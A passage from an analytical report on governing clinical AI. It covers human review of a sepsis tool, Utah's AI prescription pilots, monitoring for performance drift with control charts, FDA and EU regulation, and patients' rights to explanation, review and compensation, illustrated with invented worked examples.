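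The hospital has better options than keeping the review as it is or abandoning it. A nurse could recheck the 1,370 patients whose alerts were dismissed a few hours after the first review. At five minutes each, this would take another 114 hours a year and might catch many of the 40 missed cases. The hospital should also check whether raising the tool's alert threshold would work as well. If a higher threshold also caught 72% of cases, with fewer than 570 false alarms, the nurse's first review would add work without any benefit.

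None of this helps the 100 patients the tool misses. Giving every unflagged admission a five-minute check would take 642 hours a year, and only about one in 77 of those patients would have sepsis. Ordinary nursing observation has to catch the missed cases.

### Supervising a system that performs better than its supervisor

Human review is harder to justify if the AI system is usually right when it and the doctor disagree. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Microsoft's newer system has since outscored generalist physicians on simulated cases by a much wider margin.

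The pattern also appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions, and the AI will be right on 18 of those. If the doctor always overrides the AI when they disagree, the final score falls from 90 to 80. By this reasoning, requiring a doctor's approval to protect patients puts them at greater risk.

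But the same figures show how a weaker supervisor can help. The doctor is right on the other eight disagreements. If they overrule the AI on six of those eight, and on only two of the 18 where they are wrong, the final score rises to 94. The doctor only has to be right in most of the cases where they overrule the AI. That is plausible when the doctor knows something the AI does not, for example that a blood sample came from the wrong patient, but much less plausible when both are looking at the same scan.

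A hospital can measure whether supervision still makes care safer by comparing the AI alone with the AI under supervision. Very few systems have been tested this way on real patients. Even in the MASAI trial of breast screening, a radiologist read every scan. Until such evidence exists, it would be premature to remove the doctor because of good test scores, especially since a system that does better on average can still do worse for one group of patients.

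Even if a system did better alone, accountability would be a reason to keep a person involved, because patients can question a doctor and a professional body can discipline one. Elish (2019) doubts that this works when the person has little real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she argues that nominal supervisors of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for its failures, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI decisions a day may be easy to blame but unable to prevent errors. It seems fairer to hold the developer and the hospital responsible for how the system performs, and the doctor only for what the doctor could reasonably have caught.

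The other reason for human supervision is that an accurate prediction does not show what a patient wants, as with Watson for Oncology. A doctor can help a patient weigh longer life against side effects even if the doctor cannot change the system's prediction. If this is the purpose of supervision, the hospital should give the doctor time to talk to the patient rather than a way to approve the diagnosis.

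A framework should therefore specify which purpose each check serves. When the AI has proved better than its supervisors on real patients, requiring them to approve every output is hard to defend on safety grounds. The hospital would improve safety more by auditing results, limiting the tool to patients like those in the trials, and making sure someone can switch it off. In a report for the Council of Europe, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (2021), Mittelstadt reaches the related conclusion that robust testing before use has to replace the protection human expertise used to offer.

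### California's rule for insurers

Some laws require a human to make certain decisions, however accurate the software is. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

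The law allows insurers to have AI approve requests. That makes sense, because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas a patient who is wrongly refused may go without treatment. Insurers also save money by refusing requests, so patients have reason to want someone with professional duties to answer for each refusal.

The weakness of requiring a human decision is that a person can make one very quickly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Reviews at that speed would probably break the California law, because a reviewer could hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A regulator would have to examine the insurer's logs to find out, however. State insurance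 law also generally does not apply to employers who pay for their workers' care themselves, so many Californians lack this protection.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah, by contrast, allows its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to agree with a licensing agency to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the state's agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. As long as Doctronic keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections, the state does not enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company.

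The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances, and cannot start a new drug or change a dose. According to Fortune (2026), state officials hope to cut costs and prevent gaps in treatment, particularly in rural areas with few doctors.

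Doctronic's pilot in Utah began with a doctor approving every renewal, although Fortune reported that the AI was prescribing without human oversight. In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to a pharmacy, and the company checks 10% of cases. Doctronic was still in the first phase about seven months after the launch, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the early results. The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026. In late October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* still described any continuation as a decision for the office, not an automatic renewal.

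Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead of approving, a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the renewals, at least one doctor approved. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals on clinical grounds overly cautious.

These figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The second doctor saw only the disagreements, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, judging each one from information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, both doctors would probably have missed it. Having an outside doctor interview a sample of the patients afresh would be a much better test. Utah has told its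 medical board that an independent evaluation is under way, and that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

The state has also tightened the test for moving to the second phase. Originally, Doctronic needed 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug. Now it needs 250 within each group of medications, as well as the office's approval. This is an improvement, but even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in 80 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That rate could be too high for a drug that thousands of people take.

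Doctors have objected to the pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had signed a letter calling for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's chair said that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) criticised the members for acting outside the board's public meetings, but promised to involve the board more. The board and the department now have a joint working group.

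The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) defends the pilot by arguing that a supervised test can reveal which steps in renewing a prescription protect patients and which only cause delay. This is a good argument for running the test, since doctors may check very little when they routinely renew a prescription. But it does not show that the doctor's approval only causes delay. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

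Once a company reaches the second phase, a licensed doctor's name still appears on every renewal, but the doctor may have approved only the protocol that the AI follows. The doctor is then accountable for each renewal even though no one checked the individual patient beforehand. This arrangement is reasonable if the doctor can change the protocol or stop the system. Otherwise, the doctor is in the position Elish describes, held responsible for a system they have little control over. Who pays when a renewal harms someone is a separate matter of redress.

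In autumn 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and authorised Nolla Health to let AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. Under the company's plan, described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

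Starting with mild acne seems sensible, because the drugs are low-risk and patients can stop using them. Two independent reviewers are also better than one, though the plan does not guarantee them any information beyond the AI's questionnaire and face scan. In 2021 Mittelstadt thought that AI treating patients directly, with minimal involvement from clinicians, was still a long way off. Less than five years later, Nolla's pilot is a very narrow version of it.

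Utah can relax only its own rules, not federal ones. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal authorisation before the pilot began, and whether federal law allows only licensed humans to prescribe these drugs. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission.

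## Monitoring a system after it goes into use

A system that passed its evaluation and has a capable supervisor can still get worse after a hospital starts using it. Drift is a change in a system's performance after deployment caused by changes in patients, practice or data. It is easy to miss because the software keeps producing scores that look the same as before.

### Why performance changes

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift. Any of these could affect the sepsis tool in the invented hospital. If a large nursing home opened nearby, the tool would see more elderly patients, who can have sepsis without a fever. If doctors began ordering a particular blood test for every patient instead of only those who worried them, having had the test would no longer be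 a sign of risk. The laboratory might start reporting a result in different units, or an update to the record software might rename a field and cause the tool to treat the result as missing.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, from concept drift, in which the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes. Concept drift can occur when doctors start ordering a blood test for everyone. A tool may cope with more elderly patients if its training data included enough of them, but it will probably need retraining if a test no longer predicts the outcome as it did.

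Drift seems to be common. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies indicating that over 90% of AI models can lose accuracy over time, most often because of subtle changes in the input data, such as those caused by replacing a scanner. That figure does not show how many of the declines were large enough to harm patients. Developers also change the software. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in a 2026 analysis had received version updates.

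### What to measure and who acts

A hospital can monitor five things. For the invented sepsis tool, the plan might look like this:

| | Measure | How often | Trigger | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Range of each blood result, and share missing | Daily, automatically | A sudden shift in any input | Head of IT, with the laboratory |
| Outputs | Number of alerts | Weekly | Fewer than 27 or more than 62 | Lead sepsis nurse |
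| Accuracy | Sensitivity, overall and in group B | Every 109 sepsis cases | 80 or fewer caught | Lead sepsis doctor |
| Use | Time from alert to a nurse's visit | Monthly | Median above 30 minutes | Ward manager |
| Outcomes | Time to antibiotics, and deaths from sepsis, by group | Quarterly | Worse results in either group | Medical director |

Checks on inputs and outputs take little work, because nobody has to establish who really had sepsis, and they can give an early warning. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of the enzyme LDH, one of the model's inputs. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction. The case report suggests that the shift could have affected the final score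 if the model had given LDH more weight. A change in an input is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the predictions are wrong.

Measuring accuracy takes more time. Suppose 15% of the invented hospital's patients have both a blood culture and antibiotics. Reading those 375 records each quarter, at ten minutes each, takes about 63 hours. This review would still miss patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, so the hospital should add a random sample of the other records.

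Some developers use a language model to do this reading, and this checker can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the checker re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. If its scores change, the checker has changed rather than the clinical system. Fixed cases cannot show whether the checker is reliable for current patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases.

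A trigger is useful only if someone has the authority to respond. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions that a hospital should assign in advance: overriding the system at once, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. In the invented hospital, withdrawal could go as follows:

1. Any nurse can override an alert, and the senior nurse on duty can suspend the tool on a ward without waiting for a meeting.
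2. The hospital tells every shift that the alerts are off and restarts its previous sepsis checks, because nurses may have come to rely on the tool.
3. Doctors review recent patients whom the fault could have affected, and the hospital informs the developer and any other body it must notify.
4. The medical director restores the alerts only after the repaired tool has run silently on current patients.

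Staff should practise the second step. If nobody remembers how the ward screened for sepsis before it had the tool, hospital managers may feel unable to switch the tool off, even if it works badly.

### Control charts

Every measure varies by chance, so the hospital needs a way to tell when a change is real. One way is to use a control chart, as factories have done for about a century. Staff plot the measure at regular intervals on a chart with a line at its usual value and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures how far the figure normally strays from that line. Staff investigate any point outside the limits and treat the rest as ordinary variation.

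The sepsis tool raises about 44 alerts a week, and the chart's limits are roughly 27 and 62. If a faulty update doubled the false alarms, the weekly total would rise to about 81, and the chart would probably show the problem in the first week. But if the tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would raise only about one fewer alert a week, which nobody would notice on this chart.

A monthly chart of sensitivity is better suited to that problem, but it is slow. The hospital sees about 42 sepsis cases a month, which puts the chart's lower limit at about 61%. If the true sensitivity fell to 70%, the monthly figure would drop below that limit only about one month in ten. With the limit set at two standard deviations, it would drop below almost four months in ten, but there would also be a false signal about once every three years. The two-standard-deviation limit seems better, because a false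 signal means a few days of checking, while a missed one means late treatment for sepsis.

### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

The hospital can also calculate in advance how many sepsis cases it needs to detect a given fall:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the expected sensitivity and *p*₁ is the lower sensitivity that the hospital wants to detect. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false signal to 5% in a one-sided test for a fall. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to *p*₁ if it has happened.

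For a fall from 80% to 70%, *n* is about 109. With 500 sepsis cases a year, the hospital needs a little under three months to collect that many. During that time the tool would miss about 11 patients it would previously have caught. If the hospital repeats the test every quarter, it should expect a false signal about once every five years.

For group B, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 151 cases. The hospital sees only 50 a year, so the test would take three years, during which the tool would miss about 15 extra patients. The hospital would therefore take longest to confirm a decline in the group that the tool already serves worst.

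The hospital can shorten the wait by accepting more false signals. If it allowed a 20% chance of a false signal, it would need only 70 cases, which would take about 17 months to collect. It could also combine its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version. Meanwhile, a doctor can read the record of every group B patient whom the tool misses, since there are only about 20 a year. A few misses with the same cause, such as a blood result that arrived too late, may justify a correction long before there are enough cases for a statistical signal.

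### When a warning changes the outcome

Accuracy becomes harder to interpret once staff act on a system's predictions. Suppose nurses in the invented hospital respond so quickly that 100 of the 400 correctly flagged patients get antibiotics before their illness meets the formal definition of sepsis. The records now contain 400 sepsis cases instead of 500, and the tool flagged 300 of them. Its measured sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 75%, and the share of its alerts that are correct has fallen from 17% to 13%. The tool looks worse because it prevented illness, and a hospital that considered only these figures might switch it off.

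A harmful system can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live longest and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

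Some invented figures show what happens to the model's AUC, here its chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who died. There are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |

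Twenty more patients have died within six months, yet the model's AUC has gone up. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and leaving them untreated made that prediction more accurate.

In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, three facts show whether a model helped: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and whether the AUC rose or fell. If the outcome is bad and doctors used to treat nobody but now treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means the model helped. If they used to treat everyone but now withhold treatment from low-risk patients, a fall means the model did harm.

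They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved any treatment decision. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients with a predicted risk of 30%, fewer than 30% of them should have the bad outcome. If the rate is still 30%, either doctors treated these patients as they did before or the change in treatment made no difference.

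These results depend on the strong assumptions that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either all patients or none. Sepsis care already varied from patient to patient before any tool arrived. The evidence that harmful cases arise under ordinary conditions comes from simulations, so it does not show how often hospitals have caused such harm. A fall in AUC can also have both causes at once, as when a tool prevents some cases while drift makes it miss others. Still, the argument shows that a hospital should not judge a system by its accuracy alone.

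The remedies are partial. The hospital can record which treatments patients receive and how they fare, separately for each important group, but comparing outcomes before and after installation has the usual biases of such comparisons. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen clinicians have access to the model and the others do not. A hospital that is introducing a tool anyway could do something similar by starting on different wards in random order. This is easier to defend before there is good evidence that the tool helps. Monitoring inputs largely avoids the problem, since antibiotics given after an alert cannot change a blood result recorded before it.

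### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Public records of recalls give some idea of how often AI devices go wrong. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices cleared by the FDA. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, and 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall.

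Both studies link recalls to weak evidence before launch. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one, but the link was uncertain after they adjusted for other differences. Their clearest finding was that products combining software with hardware had a much higher risk of recall than software alone. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, in which devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. Neither shows that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

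Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the most common kind of problem was with how people used the device, reported for 12 devices. This supports monitoring how people use a device as well as how accurate it is.

Low recall rates are only weak evidence of safety, because a fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it. Adverse-event reports suggest that people often miss faults or do not report them. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, leaving fewer than 20 for all the others. The makers of the most reported products may simply have been the most diligent about reporting. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional.

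The reporting form is also poorly suited to recording drift. Its three categories are malfunction, injury and death. If a sepsis tool works as designed but misses more patients because the hospital's population has changed, it has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests adding fields for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between its training data and the patients it serves. These fields would improve the reports, but a hospital can fill them in only if it has been measuring both.

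### The rules in the United States and the European Union

A developer that wants to correct drift has to change the device, and significant changes normally require a new submission to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way to get approval in advance. In the original application, the developer includes a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

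The developer of Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease, has updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. The developer also had to test it on patients who were not in the retraining data, and to check that it was not inferior to the old version in particular subgroups. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan does not give blanket permission for a system to keep learning by itself or for a developer to add new uses.

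Approving planned updates in advance seems sensible, since a slow approval process could leave hospitals with a version known to be faulty. But an update that improves average performance may still make the system worse at a particular hospital. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and how the developer will tell users about an update. A hospital can use the summary to arrange a silent run of each new version, and it should restart its control charts when the version changes.

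The FDA has been slower to settle how to measure performance in use. In 2025, it requested comments on which measures, data and triggers people already use, and said it was not proposing any policy. In August 2026, it also asked about monitoring in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), which received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive had said in November that it was looking for hospitals to help develop the method. AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026). For now, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause them, whether or not AI is involved.

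EU law is more explicit. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system that gathers and analyses data on a device throughout its lifetime, to report serious incidents, and to issue safety notices when they correct a device in use. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor whether those systems continue to meet its requirements, and deployers to monitor how the systems operate and inform the developer of risks. These requirements are among the postponed high-risk duties and do not apply yet.

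The AI Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the developer defined the change in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, so developers cannot yet be sure which updates are exempt.

### Who pays, and what a small hospital can do

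The American Hospital Association argues that developers must be responsible for the integrity of the tools they sell, because hospitals often cannot examine how those tools work. Manufacturers prefer to rely on controls they already have. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists complaint handling and feedback monitoring among these. Complaints are useful for faults that people notice, but a nurse is unlikely to notice and report that an alert failed to appear.

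*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and hospitals to check that a tool is safe in their own workflow. This division seems broadly right, although the developer cannot measure sensitivity without the hospital's diagnoses. It would be fair for the developer to pay for most of the analysis, since it profits from the tool and can spread the cost over many customers. The hospital would still have to provide staff time, about 250 hours a year for the record reviews described above.

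However, the hospital association also asks the FDA to exempt certain decision-support tools from any monitoring standards, arguing that clinicians independently review their recommendations. If a sepsis tool fell under that exemption, the developer would have no duty under those standards to check for drift, and the clinician's review would not help patients the tool never flagged.

Small hospitals have fewer staff and fewer cases. One with 1,000 admissions and 50 sepsis cases a year would need more than two years to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Ten such hospitals could detect it in under three months by pooling their data, if the fall affected all of them. If it affected only one, the combined figure would hardly change. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes monitoring each site separately and then combining the signals,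 which would let a group of hospitals look for both shared faults and faults at a single site.

Shared software can reduce the cost of monitoring. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a free platform, used at six hospitals, that runs imaging models on site and records clinicians' feedback on each version. A hospital still needs staff to install and maintain the platform, and many rural hospitals lack them, according to the association's letter.

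Even so, a small hospital can do some useful monitoring at little cost. It can count alerts every week and have software check for missing inputs. With only about ten missed sepsis cases a year, a doctor can review all of them. The purchase contract can require the developer to report the tool's performance at similar hospitals, give notice of every update and help the hospital stop using the tool if it needs to. Staff can also report errors to ECRI, which investigates reports about AI tools and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. A hospital that cannot do this much should probably not buy a tool whose failures could go unnoticed and kill patients, although its patients would then lose any benefit a good tool could bring.

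## Redress for patients who are harmed or wrongly refused care

Redress is what someone can obtain after a wrong. Monitoring can show that the sepsis tool missed a patient, but it does not help that patient. Redress has five parts, and each depends on records that the hospital or insurer must make at the time, because staff can seldom reconstruct them later.

| Part | What the patient gets | Record it needs |
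|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was involved | Confirmation that staff used a system, and for what | An entry in the patient's file naming the tool and its version |
| An explanation | The reasons for the decision and the AI's part in it | The inputs, score and alert threshold at the time, and the tool's test results for similar patients |
| A fresh decision | A new judgement by someone free to reach a different one | The medical evidence, the original reasons, and the reviewer's name and reasons |
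| Compensation | Money for an injury, or for care the patient had to buy | Times of alerts, visits and treatment; bills; the contract between hospital and developer |
| Prevention of a repetition | A corrected tool or procedure | Complaints sorted by cause, version and patient group, with what changed afterwards |

Which part of redress matters most depends on the harm. A new decision matters most to a patient whose insurer has just stopped paying for rehabilitation, provided it comes within days, but it does not help a patient whose sepsis an AI tool missed last month.

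The hypothetical hospital also has to keep the tool's scores that don't trigger an alert. Otherwise, the 100 patients with sepsis whom the tool misses each year will have no evidence of how it scored them.

### What a patient needs to know to contest a diagnosis

To contest a decision is to challenge it in a way that the people responsible have to answer. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that this is what explainable AI should mean for patients. A bare right to say "I disagree" is empty, in their view, so they work out what a patient would have to know to disagree effectively. They arrive at 13 pieces of information about four aspects of a diagnosis:

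| What the patient can contest | What the patient must be able to learn |
|---|---|
| The use of personal data | The types of data used; where they came from |
| Bias | What data the system learned from; who labelled it; which biases anyone tested for |
| Performance | How accurate the system is; how anyone tested this; the main inputs behind this diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a reconsideration |
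| The division of work | What the AI did; what the professionals did; who is legally responsible |

According to Ploug and Holm, the only thing doctors must always tell patients is that a professional used advice from an AI. Developers and hospitals must be able to supply the rest of this information on request, and hospitals must train staff to explain it.

If the invented tool missed a group B patient's sepsis, the patient could learn in this way that the tool catches only 60% of cases in that group. That would support an initial claim of bias, and Ploug and Holm think the patient would then have a right to have their own case investigated. The hospital might, for example, alter details in the patient's record and see whether the tool's score changed.

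Ploug and Holm maintain that none of this makes a system less accurate, because most of the 13 items concern how it was built and tested, not its inner calculations. That is largely right, but it is harder to supply the main inputs behind a particular diagnosis. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm themselves doubt that current methods can answer patients' questions. They argue that these methods mostly show which inputs matter to a system in general, whereas a patient wants to know "why do you think I have X?", meaning why X rather than the disease a neighbour had with the same symptoms. This is too sweeping, because LIME, one of their examples, was designed to explain single predictions, although its simplified account can be misleading. Still, buying software with an "explain" button does not ensure that a hospital can give its patients an explanation.

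The 2020 account covers what patients can find out, but its larger gap is that it doesn't say who decides a challenge, how quickly, or what happens if the patient is right. Holm (2024) includes a right to a second opinion in a list of patients' rights, which comes closer to giving the patient a fresh decision. The 2020 account also assumes that health care decisions are made in the patient's interest. Ploug and Holm accept that people may need stronger rights where interests conflict, as in finance. By that reasoning, a patient challenging an insurer's refusal should be entitled to more than the 13 items.

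### Why the Jaume I panel dropped contestability

Redress appears on many lists of values, including WHO's, but the experts in the Jaume I survey did not agree to include contestability, which is in the *Table of Excluded Items* along with penalties for non-compliance. The table also contains a statement, classed as "unstable", that people must have a right to an explanation because they cannot properly challenge an algorithm's results.

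The organisers give no reasons, but the survey's wording suggests some. The final questionnaire listed contestability, without defining it, alongside empathy and teamwork, and asked whether professionals should integrate it into their practice. An expert could easily believe that patients should be able to appeal without seeing contestability as a virtue for a nurse. The statement about explanations combined a factual claim with a right, so anyone who doubted the claim had a reason to reject the whole statement.

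The experts seem to have been uncomfortable with an unfamiliar term more than opposed to redress, although they may also have objected to the idea itself, for instance because they feared that patients would dispute sound diagnoses. They apparently accepted several questions for auditing hospitals about how many complaints people have made about medical AI and how the hospital responded, since none of these is among the excluded items. A framework can avoid the unfamiliar term by describing the arrangement, for example "a doctor who was not involved will review a refusal within three days".

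### Legal rights to an explanation and a review

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives some patients a legal right to contest certain decisions that software makes without human involvement. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* distinguishes this right from the right to human intervention, since asking for a person to step in is not the same as asking for a different result. Patients may also express their point of view, but nobody has to act on it.

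*The Right to Explanation in AI* describes a similar rule for health bodies in Quebec. A patient can ask which information led to an automated decision and what the main reasons and factors were, and can put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

Both rules apply only to fully automated decisions, so a hospital or insurer may try to avoid them by having a person approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

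The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems whose uses the Act lists, not those that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it would probably not help a patient whom the sepsis tool missed on a ward. It would cover a public authority's use of AI to decide who is eligible for health care, but it does not clearly cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. It is also unclear how much patients can do with the right until the postponed duties for listed systems apply.

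### Who can be liable, and what a claimant must prove

A patient seeking compensation may be able to sue up to three parties. A clinician may be liable for careless treatment. The hospital may be liable for its employees' carelessness, and for its own carelessness in choosing, installing or monitoring a tool. The developer may be liable for carelessness or for supplying a defective product.

Few governments have settled how these rules apply to AI. In WHO's survey of 50 countries in its European Region, published in November 2025, only four (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, while 43 (86%) named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using it. In the other 46 countries, general negligence and product liability law still applies, but neither patients nor their doctors can be sure how a court would apply it.

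In a negligence claim, the patient usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused an injury. An opaque system makes the last two hard to prove. The patient may be unable to find out why the tool gave no warning, and each defendant can blame another. For example, the nurse relied on the tool, the hospital relied on the developer's tests, and the developer suspects that the hospital's data was faulty.

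Even complete information may not be enough for a harmed patient to win a claim. Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis tool carelessly left it less sensitive for group B, and all 20 of the group's missed patients suffer serious injuries. If the tool had caught 82% of cases, as it does in group A, it would have missed nine, so the fault accounts for 11 of the 20 misses, or 55%. If nurses would have acted on 80% of the extra alerts in time to prevent the injury, the chance that the fault caused any one patient's injury is 0.55 × 0.80, or 44%. Many courts require a cause to be more likely than not, so all 20 claims could fail even though the fault injured about nine people.

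The patients' individual records might show which claims are stronger, which is another reason to keep them. Some courts also award partial compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer is therefore liable for an injury that a defect in its software causes, however careful it was. The directive also makes a defect easier to prove:

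- **Disclosure.** If a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
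- **Presumed cause.** Once there is a proven defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the cause or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the group B example, the third presumption would help the patients, since late treatment is what one would expect from a tool that misses sepsis. But the developer might then use the 44% figure to argue that its fault probably did not injure the patient who is suing.

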